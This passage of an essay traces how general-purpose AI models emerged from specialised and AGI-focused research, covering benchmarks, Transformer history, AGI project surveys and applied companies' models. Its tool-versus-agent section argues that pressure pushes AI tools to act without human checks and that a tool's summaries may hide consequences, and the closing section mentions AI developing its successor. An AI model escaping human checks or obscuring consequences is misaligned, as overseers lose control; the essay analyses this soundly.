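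In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a small NVIDIA language model, which uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token, on 1.2 million worked answers to programming problems. Its score on single attempts at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, rose from 21.7% to 48.5%. NVIDIA's much larger general model, which uses 55 billion parameters for each token and so needs roughly 18 times as much calculation, scored 45.5%. On two other sets of contest problems, the small model came within three percentage points of the large one.

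The small model was already a general language model before it learned this, and another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the 1.2 million answers. Ficek and colleagues also found that when running costs matter less, a stronger model with a little extra training can outperform a weaker one with much more.

### Programming and mathematics contests

Contests offer some of the clearest comparisons of specialised and general systems. In 2024, OpenAI built a version of its o1 model for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares that version with o3, its general successor.

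The contest version, o1-ioi, had extra reinforcement learning on programming. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. They split each problem into the parts that earn separate marks, generated 10,000 programs for each part, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs. They then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Choosing submissions at random would have scored 156.

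OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with no strategy designed for the contest. It generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had developed its own way to check difficult answers. It wrote a slow, simple program and compared the results with those of its fast one.

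This does not show that generality itself improved the score, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning. Ratings on the contest site CodeForces separate the effects a little. The ordinary o1 was rated 1673, the contest version 2214, and o3 2724. Specialisation greatly improved o1, but OpenAI's next general model overtook the specialised version.

Specialisation can still help a team that wants to win a particular contest. Ficek and colleagues tuned NVIDIA's large model for the 2026 IOI and ran it during the contest under the same time and submission limits as the students. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. Much of the model's score probably came from a procedure that generates hundreds of programs, submits a few, and uses their marks to guide the next round. On the 2025 problems, that procedure raised an earlier version's score from 304 to 502.

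The final adjustments for the 2026 contest may have made little difference. With the standard procedure, the system averaged 521.72 over five later runs, and the best run beat the live result. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, the model tuned for the contest scored 59.4%, while GLM-5.2, the general model that supplied its worked answers, scored 66.0%.

AI for mathematics changed in a similar way between 2024 and 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, the company used AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for proving theorems. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which software can check every step. The systems took two to three days to solve four of the six problems,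 scoring 28 points out of 42. In 2025, a version of the general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and solved five within the contest's 4.5 hours, scoring 35 points.

The two contests had different problems, and DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions, and some general tips for olympiad problems. The winner was again a general model with some specialised preparation. DeepMind also kept working on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, because a computer can check that a proof in a formal language is correct, unlike a proof in ordinary prose.

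### Proteins and hurricanes

Protein design is a harder test for general models, since biologists already have excellent specialised software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The table compares these models with specialised ones, using figures from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage.

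| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a fixed piece of structure (computer test) | 43.7%, by an unreleased model | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape (computer test) | 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Predict how a small molecule fits a protein (computer test) | 93%, by GPT-6.2 | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Design small proteins that attach to a target (laboratory test) | 10.9%, by GPT-6.2 | RFdiffusion: 19%, in its original paper |

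The general models do best in the computer tests. In the first test, however, only OpenAI's unreleased research model beat RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it. The models may also have memorised some of the test material during training, as oaoage notes, and they are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

In the laboratory test, 35 of 322 designs (11%) attached to their targets. The 19% for RFdiffusion comes from a separate study, so the gap may partly reflect easier targets in that study. GPT-6.2 took over only one step of the design work, producing the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences for those shapes and chose which candidates to make.

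OpenAI itself also makes a specialised life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, which can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It did better than the general GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a test of skills such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, according to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. On another life-science test it beat the newer GPT-5.5 and general models from Google and xAI, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*. A specialised version can evidently still be worth selling, though six tasks out of eleven is a small lead.

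Specialised AI has a much stronger position in hurricane forecasting. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's weather model predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than any other publicly available model in the 2026 season up to early September. The model also beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters use it as one of their sources.

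In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

These forecasts competed mainly with conventional weather models and human forecasters, not with a general AI model. But they show that a narrow system can be among the best tools in its field while general models improve quickly elsewhere. Weather forecasting suits narrow systems because the data are mostly measurements, the output is always a forecast, and knowing about contract law or chemistry would not help. In the break-even formula, *c* would be close to *s*.

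### Why narrow tools gain autonomy

Companies can also make a narrow product more useful by letting it act. A route planner that only gives directions is less useful than a car that drives itself, and a program that recommends shares is less useful to a trading firm than one that buys them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that AGI could be a "tool" rather than an "agent". He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. A tool works out which action would best achieve some result and explains its calculation to the user, while an agent works out the action and carries it out. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one; a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software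 worked this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied a month later. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he argued that a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, and that few leading thinkers on AGI had proposed one. Part of the difficulty is that Karnofsky's tool explains its plans to its user, and a short summary of a complicated plan may omit the one consequence that would have made the user refuse.

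The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools would not remain tools for long even if they were safe. One reason is speed. Suppose people take up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and the software's part becomes *m* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*m*).

If a human check takes half the time needed to make a decision, making the software ten times faster speeds up decisions only 1.8 times. Even instantaneous software would only double the speed. The faster the software becomes, the more a company gains by removing the check, and a high-frequency trading firm that kept it could hardly compete.

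People may also stop adding much to the result. Gwern describes contests in which people played chess with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, they mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, look up what it doesn't know, and spend longer on harder questions. In principle it should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only give advice. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful.

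A tool's own advice could also lead its owner to give it more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) considers a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable, so the best plan may well be to let it act. AI laboratories are also making their systems more autonomous because users want this and it makes business sense, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?* on the website If Anyone Builds It.

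There are good objections to Gwern's argument. Spreadsheets and word processors have stayed passive for decades, and autonomous versions have not replaced them. Software can also do much more than give advice without having complete freedom. For instance, a program that chooses which examples to learn from is acting in a sense, but this gives it no power over the outside world.

Software can also become more autonomous without becoming more general. A reader of Gwern's essay who works in high-frequency trading thought the industry had some of the most autonomous AI in use, but said firms tightly restrict what these systems can do. A program that only places orders can run all day without a human and without understanding contracts. It would need to understand them if the firm also let it negotiate with suppliers, hire lawyers and deal with whatever went wrong.

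## How today's general-purpose models came about

General-purpose models now exist, so there is one real case to check these arguments against. Most of the methods came from work on practical problems, especially translation. A laboratory that was already trying to build AGI decided to use them for very large, general models, and it needed a technology company's money.

### Chips from video games, language models from speech recognition

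Developers train most of today's models on graphics processors, which companies such as Nvidia first built for video games. Displaying a game means calculating the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, so the chips do a huge number of simple calculations at once. Training a neural network takes much the same kind of arithmetic. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use the chips for other kinds of calculation, but gamers remained its main customers for years.

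In 2014, a gaming card was still good enough for important AI research. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio trained some of the models in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) on such a card, Nvidia's Titan Black. For *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues used eight P100s, which Nvidia had designed for data centres.

Language models first became useful in speech recognition. In the 1970s, researchers at IBM built them by counting how often words followed one another in large collections of text. These models were good enough for choosing between sentences that sounded alike.

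Translation software later used language models in a similar way. Bahdanau and colleagues explain that one part of the system produced possible translations and a language model helped rank them. So for decades, language models mostly scored sentences that other programs had produced, whereas a modern chatbot uses one to write its sentences.

### Attention and the problem of long sentences

Bahdanau and colleagues, who worked at universities in Germany and Canada, wanted to improve the translation of long sentences. The first neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into a list of numbers and produced the translation from that list. The list was always the same length, so a sentence of 50 words got no more space than a sentence of five.

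One test sentence was about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital. The older kind of system translated the first half correctly, but its French then based this right on the doctor's state of health instead of his status as a health care worker.

Their solution, now called attention, keeps a separate list of numbers, *h*, for each word of the original. Before the system writes a new word, it gives each of the *n* original words a score, *e*, for how relevant it is at that moment. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of word *j* is

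αⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ)/(exp(*e*₁) + … + exp(*e*ₙ)),

and the system chooses the new word with the help of the weighted average α₁*h*₁ + … + αₙ*h*ₙ.

To translate "the man" into French, for example, the system needs the word "man" to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". If the full sentence is "the man slept" and its three words have scores of 1, 1 and −2, their weights are about 49%, 49% and 2%, so the choice depends almost entirely on "the" and "man". The system learns to score words as it learns to translate, so nobody has to label which ones matter.

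On test sentences without rare words, attention raised the score from 26.7 to 34.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Longer training raised the score to 36.2, slightly above the 35.6 for Moses, a conventional system. Moses still scored higher when the test included rare words.

Bahdanau and colleagues hoped their design would lead to "a better understanding of natural languages in general", but warned that its use might be limited in tasks other than translation because it needs a weight for every pair of original and translated words. Two 30-word texts need 900 weights, while two 3,000-word texts need 9 million. They thought this was manageable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words.

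In 2014 they also remarked that, to improve translation, it might be possible to first train part of the system on a much larger collection of text in a single language. OpenAI later built its GPT models around this kind of preliminary training.

### The Transformer

Vaswani and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, wanted translation systems that were better and faster to train. Existing systems processed a sentence one word at a time, with each step waiting for the one before. This wasted much of the power of graphics processors, which are fast because they do many calculations at once. The new design, the Transformer, instead used attention to connect every word directly with every other, and could process all the words of a sentence together during training.

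The largest version of the Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training. The best previous result was 26.4, from a combination of several models that needed more than three times as much computation. A smaller Transformer, trained in 12 hours, also beat that result, scoring 27.3.

Vaswani and colleagues expected their design to be useful for other tasks. They trained another Transformer to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, found that it did "surprisingly well", and planned to try images, audio and video. Engineers could use the same design for many tasks by training a new model for each one, but the paper does not describe a single model that could do them all.

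This was not AGI research by the usual standards of the time either. About half the team worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) excluded Google Brain from its list of AGI projects as "not sufficiently focused on AGI".

The methods came from open research on practical problems, which is neither quite applied work nor AGI research. Both translation teams were researchers who published their methods for anyone to use, and neither would have stopped once it had a translator that sold.

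### The laboratories that wanted general AI

DeepMind and OpenAI were trying to build general AI well before either had a general language model. DeepMind's researchers wrote in a 2016 paper, quoted by Fitzgerald and colleagues, that they work "from the premise that AI needs to be general". OpenAI's website described its task as "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, explicitly to develop AGI.

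These statements do not explain why OpenAI chose language models. DeepMind had been pursuing the same aim since 2010 and had belonged to Google since 2014, yet OpenAI built GPT-3 first, so wanting AGI and having rich backers was evidently not enough to produce it.

OpenAI's first three GPT models were all Transformers trained to predict text. The table shows how they changed, using figures from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. CoQA tests a model's ability to answer conversational questions about a passage.

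| Model | Parameters | How a user gives it a new task | CoQA score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | About 100 million | Trains it further on thousands of examples | Not given |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Describes the task in the text | 55 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Describes the task, with or without a few examples | 81.5 without examples, 85.0 with several |

GPT-1 could learn many tasks, but somebody had to collect examples and train a new version for each. The important change in GPT-2 was that it could attempt a task from its description alone, though usually badly. It answered only 4% of questions correctly on a test called Natural Questions, and on CoQA it scored more than 35 points below the best specially trained system.

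### Why OpenAI expected a larger model to be more general

Brown and colleagues had a reason to think that size would help. Earlier work had found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, *C*:

loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *b* is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Two of the team, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, used such curves to predict that a giant model would keep improving.

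However, the curve predicts only the loss, not what the model will be able to do. The team hypothesized that the ability to do a new task from a description might also grow with size, because it draws on many skills the model has already learned. To test this, they trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters.

The results mostly supported them. Larger models did better on most tasks and gained more from seeing examples in the prompt. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, which matched or beat specially trained models that also had to answer from memory. The team checked whether test questions had appeared in the training data and found that the overlap made little difference to most scores.

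Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to find out whether it would be general, so it was not a by-product of other work. They complained that each new task required a new set of examples, and they wanted language software to have the "fluidity and generality" of a person.

The team behind GPT-3 had modest expectations by later standards. Their 2020 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", concluded that very large language models might be "an important ingredient" in general language systems. It said that prediction alone would probably reach a limit, and suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and training on human judgements, all of which developers have since added. GPT-3 had trouble with simple questions about the physical world, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. The team could not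 tell how often the model was learning a new task from the prompt and how often it was recognising one from its training.

### What other people seeking AGI expected

Many people trying to build AGI had chosen quite different methods. Fitzgerald and colleagues gathered most of their data between June and September 2020, just after OpenAI published GPT-3. They describe a dispute over whether deep learning, the use of large neural networks, could ever lead to AGI. The critics they cite as thinking it was fundamentally limited include Pei Wang and Claes Strannegård, who each led an AGI project on their list.

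Money had also gone to simulating the brain, which was the aim of two of the four largest AGI projects in 2020, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The survey mentions one small company, Real AI in Hong Kong, that had worked on the premise that deep learning could scale up to AGI, but it was inactive by 2020.

This suggests that GPT-3's breadth would have surprised a good part of the field, although it is evidence of what people believed beforehand, not of how they reacted. Some may have found the model impressive without changing their minds about AGI. Voss, who had a project on the 2020 list, still argued in 2023 that generative AI research did not count as work on AGI.

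People inside OpenAI were less surprised, since Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted further gains and Ilya Sutskever had long argued for scaling up this kind of model. Sutskever had also worked on neural translation before OpenAI existed, and Bahdanau and colleagues built on that work. Methods from translation thus reached an AGI laboratory partly through people who worked on both.

### The AGI projects of 2017 and 2020

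Two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counted groups that said they were working on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 2020, across 37 countries.

The number of projects probably changed very little in those three years. For the second survey, researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With the better search, they found that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017, including at least six that had no public website until later. Both totals are lower bounds, because the researchers used only public information and searched mainly in English.

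Most of the 72 projects belong to one of three clusters:

- companies that say they want to benefit humanity and are active on AI safety, including DeepMind and OpenAI;
- university projects that want to advance knowledge and do little on safety;
- companies, mostly small, that have various goals and do little on safety.

The projects also varied widely in size. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had roughly 50 or more. The survey left out another 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of it. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that some of these used the term to attract attention, which is another reason to treat stated aims with caution.

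Today's best models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they can be traced to only two of the 72 projects, OpenAI and DeepMind, together with Google Brain, which the survey had excluded. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. Anthropic did not exist in 2020, but its founders came from OpenAI and included Dario Amodei, who had led the research on GPT-3. Other large companies on the list, such as Microsoft and Tencent, now train general models too, as does Alibaba, where the survey had found only narrow AI.

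An AGI project picked at random in 2020 had a 1 in 36 chance of being one of those two. Among the four largest projects, the chance was 1 in 2, and the other two were working on brain simulations. Size was a much better guide than a stated interest in AGI.

"Dedicated research" is therefore too broad to be much use in a forecast. It includes both OpenAI and a hobbyist who hopes to upload human minds. In the race model, a handful of programmes would account for nearly all of *D*, so counting projects would be a poor way to estimate it.

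### Who could afford the training

The amount of computation each step required helps to explain why a company took the last one. Bahdanau and colleagues trained their best model on a single graphics card in about ten days, which a university could easily afford. The largest Transformer for English-to-German translation needed about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations. GPT-3 needed several thousand petaflop/s-days (each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), more than 10,000 times as much computation as the translator.

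OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In 2019, it set up a company that limited investors' profits so it could raise more money, and Microsoft invested later that year.

Participants in the 2011 poll gave industry, academia and the military about equal chances of building human-level AI first. Industry went on to train the general-purpose models, though universities contributed essential ideas, including attention. The military seems to have played a small part, as far as is publicly known. Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections at only nine of the 72 projects, mostly through funding for basic research.

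### How much the history says about AGI

Today's leading general-purpose models came mostly from efforts to build general AI, and none began as a practical product that turned out to be general by accident. Their methods came mostly from research on practical problems, though AGI laboratories also made important contributions. For example, DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on training AI from human preferences as part of their safety research, and OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT more helpful. The organisations that built the leading models were mostly companies with access to a great deal of computing power.

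General-purpose models might easily have come from a company that had not set out to build them. Before GPT-3, the largest language models of its kind were from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters respectively. All three companies had commercial reasons to want better language software. If OpenAI had never existed, one of them might well have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters a few years later while trying to improve a search engine or sell more chips. The company would probably have noticed its models becoming more general along the way, so this would have been the broadening route rather than an accident.

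A single case should also change a forecast only slightly. Suppose one theory is that dedicated programmes take nine out of ten major steps towards general AI, and another is that they take half. Someone who thinks the two theories equally likely gives a 70% chance that a dedicated programme will take the next step. If one does, the probability of the first theory should rise from 50% to 64% (0.45/0.70), and the forecast for the following step from 70% to 76%.

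Counting GPT, Gemini and Claude as three separate cases would add little evidence, because their developers used the same published methods and many of Anthropic's early staff had worked at OpenAI.

Since 2020, applied companies have also become able to start from a general model. The best models are still unreliable in ordinary jobs, and the companies that do those jobs may have the most useful data for making them reliable. Applied companies could therefore play a larger part in developing AGI than they did in developing general-purpose AI.

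## Companies that moved from applications to general models

Several companies that began with a practical product, including a trading firm, a food-delivery company, a social network and a maker of programming tools, now train their own general models. All of them chose to do this, so none is an example of general AI arising by accident. They differ in how much the original product had to do with the move to general models.

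### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to choose its trades, is a real counterpart to the invented trading firm. It was the first fund of its kind in China to raise more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. For years it collected graphics chips and built supercomputers to analyse financial data. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) reports that High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021.

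In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would go beyond investment and "explore the essence of AGI". A month later it set up DeepSeek as an independent research group with Liang in charge, according to Fortune (2025).

Liang explained the decision that May in 暗涌Waves' interview *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). He said the new models had no direct connection with finance, so they needed a separate company. Many of High-Flyer's first employees had worked on AI and tried a lot of other fields before succeeding in finance, and Liang thought AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could attempt next. His account may be incomplete, because High-Flyer had lost money after the authorities cracked down on its kind of trading. Fortune describes the move into advanced AI partly as a response to further pressure from regulators.

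Trading supplied money, chips and engineers, and DeepSeek then trained new models on general text, using the published Transformer design. Neither account describes a trading program becoming general. Caixin Global (2025) adds that Chinese venture investors prefer straightforward business models, so a laboratory with no product might have struggled to raise the money elsewhere.

DeepSeek is a dedicated research programme that grew out of an applied firm. Its history supports the premise that applied work has the money, but that money went toward general AI only because Liang chose to spend it that way.

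### Meituan and Xiaohongshu

Meituan, best known in China for delivering meals, published a general language model called LongCat-Flash in September 2025. The model has 560 billion parameters but uses only about 27 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token to a few of its many "experts". DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese AI company Moonshot had already released models with this kind of design.

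LongCat-Flash could handle a wide range of tasks from its first release. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) compared it with six other models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills. It scored highest on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with 89.7%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics test, it scored 61.3%, behind Alibaba's Qwen3 at 68.3% but ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 at 49.3%.

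A year later, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) described Meituan's system for writing research reports. The system first plans what evidence each section needs. Several agents then write the sections separately, with citations, and others edit the assembled draft. Writing research reports has little to do with delivering meals, so Meituan is evidently not limiting its models to its original business.

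Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), which runs a social network similar to Instagram, released an open model in 2025. Its newer model, dots-note-3.0, scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 the year before. Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, also reported a perfect score, according to *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (AFP, 2026).

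These results show that companies from outside AI research can match the best laboratories' results from the previous year on a hard test, but not that they are level with the laboratories now. Less than two months later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far harder than any olympiad question.

In August, Xiaohongshu released a related model as an assistant for everyday problems with no standard answer, such as renovating a home or planning a wedding, according to 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026). The company did not make mathematics its main selling point. Renovating a home takes broad competence because it involves budgets, contracts, schedules and taste. By 2026, however, a company with such a problem could deliberately train a general model, because others had published the methods.

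Both companies broadened their business, but neither expanded its original software into a general model. Meituan's delivery app is still for ordering meals, and its language model is a separate project. It is unclear whether either company is aiming at AGI.

### Cursor

Cursor fits the broadening route better, because its product widened step by step. The company began with software that completed the next few lines of a program, and now sells what it calls "AI teammates" that can take on whole tasks.

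Cursor's own models were specialized at first. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Composer 2, from March 2026, as "a specialized model designed for agentic software engineering". According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor started with Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, trained it further on data that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in realistic copies of Cursor's own product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 used the same base model and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

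Cursor then announced a partnership with SpaceX, the rocket company, which had merged with the AI laboratory xAI two months earlier. Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute", or short of computing power. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX mainly wanted a good coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

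The partnership's first model, Grok 4.5, was much broader than a coding agent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its release in July, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it "the first we've built for more than software engineering". The engineers had trained Composer 2.5 to specialize in coding, but for Grok 4.5 they kept the data "deliberately broader" and added science problems, research papers and other office work. They also used trillions of tokens from Cursor's records of how programmers and agents work. Reed complained that most text describes work instead of recording it. Cursor has unusually many records of work, though they mostly cover one profession.

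Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports results for a later model. The model scored 19.6% on a test of legal work, compared with 6.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on clinical reasoning, scoring 56.7% against Fable's 62.1% and Sol's 60.5%. On long command-line tasks, it scored 37.6% and Fable scored 57.9%. Cursor chose which tests to publish, but the scores show that the model can compete with those of the leading laboratories in other fields as well as programming.

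Even so, other organisations supplied much of the general ability behind Cursor's broader product. Kimi K2.5 was already general when Cursor specialised it, so Cursor did not turn a narrow system into a general one. To build a broad model of its own, Cursor needed an AI laboratory's computers and its help with training. Cursor's announcement does not mention AGI, although its goal of a model for "anything else you do on a computer" is close to Mollick's definition of AGI.

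| Company | First product | Its own general model | What it built on | AGI a stated aim? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer | Share trading | 2023, through DeepSeek | Published methods | Yes, from the start | Dedicated research programme paid for by trading |
| Meituan | Meal delivery | 2025 | Published methods | Unclear | Separate general model |
| Xiaohongshu | Social network | 2025 | Published methods | Unclear | Separate general model |
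| Cursor | Code completion | 2026, with SpaceXAI | An open model, then an AI laboratory's computers | Not in its announcement | Broadened product |

All four companies started after GPT-3 had shown that a large language model could be general. They are evidence that applied companies can follow a known method, which is much easier than finding one.

### How coding agents spread to other office work

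Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, have also spread beyond programming. A coding agent reads files, writes and runs programs, looks at the results and tries again. Much office work also consists of changing files, and the agent needs no new ability for many of these jobs. For example, it can write a program to combine 50 spreadsheets or find the unpaid invoices in a folder.

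People who were not programmers soon began using the agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. People from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. Those who knew more about the subject got more work from Claude per instruction.

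This is clearer evidence of a wider range of users than of a wider range of work, since writing a program for an accountant is still programming. OpenAI's staff moved further from programming when they used Codex to pass ideas between the Navier–Stokes groups.

Anthropic also built Cowork, a product for such work that lets people who do not program give Claude tasks involving their own files. By June 2026, its economic researchers were including Cowork in their regular study of how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) says that chat transcripts alone "no longer fully capture" that use.

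Coding agents' skills did not fully carry over to other work. In tests that April, the agents had failed at complex business workflows. Developers have responded with more training. Cursor and SpaceXAI, for instance, trained Grok 4.7 to work inside Grok Bot, an assistant for general tasks, and say this improved its conversation and office work.

The models inside Claude Code and Codex were general before either product existed. Anthropic and OpenAI packaged a general model for programmers, and then for other people too. This broadening happened inside research laboratories, so it does not show that a programming tool can become general without such a laboratory. Cursor had the programming tool first and had to get the general model from elsewhere.

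### How far ahead the laboratories are

If an applied company starts from one of the best open models, that model's lag behind proprietary models gives a rough idea of how far behind the company starts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting the days since a proprietary model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

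Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index, which combines many tests. The average difference in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual lag higher, at 6 to 18 months, and describes its stability as remarkable given the open laboratories' far smaller budgets. The three estimates use different methods, so together they do not show whether the gap is shrinking.

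All of these comparisons probably understate the laboratories' lead, because they include only publicly available models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model, for example, was internal.

An applied company also needs time to adapt the open model it downloads. If the model is three months behind and the adaptation takes six, the finished product will be about nine months behind unless the company's own training makes up some of the difference. Composer 2.5 suggests that such training can make up much of the difference in one field. A company aiming at AGI would need to do this in every field at once, which is much harder.

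User feedback is another possible advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that laboratories with closed models could pull ahead by continually training them on how people respond. But any company with a popular product, such as Cursor, also has this advantage. A developer that only publishes weights sees much less of what its users do.

The same essay predicts that businesses will use open models more for repetitive tasks, which will attract investment in small, specialised ones. If so, many applied companies will build narrower software on open models, for the cost reasons already described, and will never compete with the laboratories.

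### Whether automated research widens the gap

The laboratories also use their models to develop better ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it is not obvious when an AI is leading a project rather than helping with it, so the rise is more informative than the exact figure.

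Anthropic also had Claude choose the next step at difficult moments in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses how this could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and might never do so.

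If Claude's 26% share refers to working time, and Claude did its part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

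What this does to the gap depends on whether the followers speed up too. Suppose the laboratories begin to progress *s* times as fast as they do now and their followers *f* times as fast. If the lag today is *L* days, then after *t* days it will be

*t* − (*f* × *t* − *L*)/*s*,

once the followers have passed the level the laboratories are at today. The table starts from Raschka's 93 days and shows the lag a year later. The speeds are only illustrations.

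| Laboratories' speed (*s*) | Followers' speed (*f*) | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93 days |
| 1.5 | 1 | 184 days |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 123 days |
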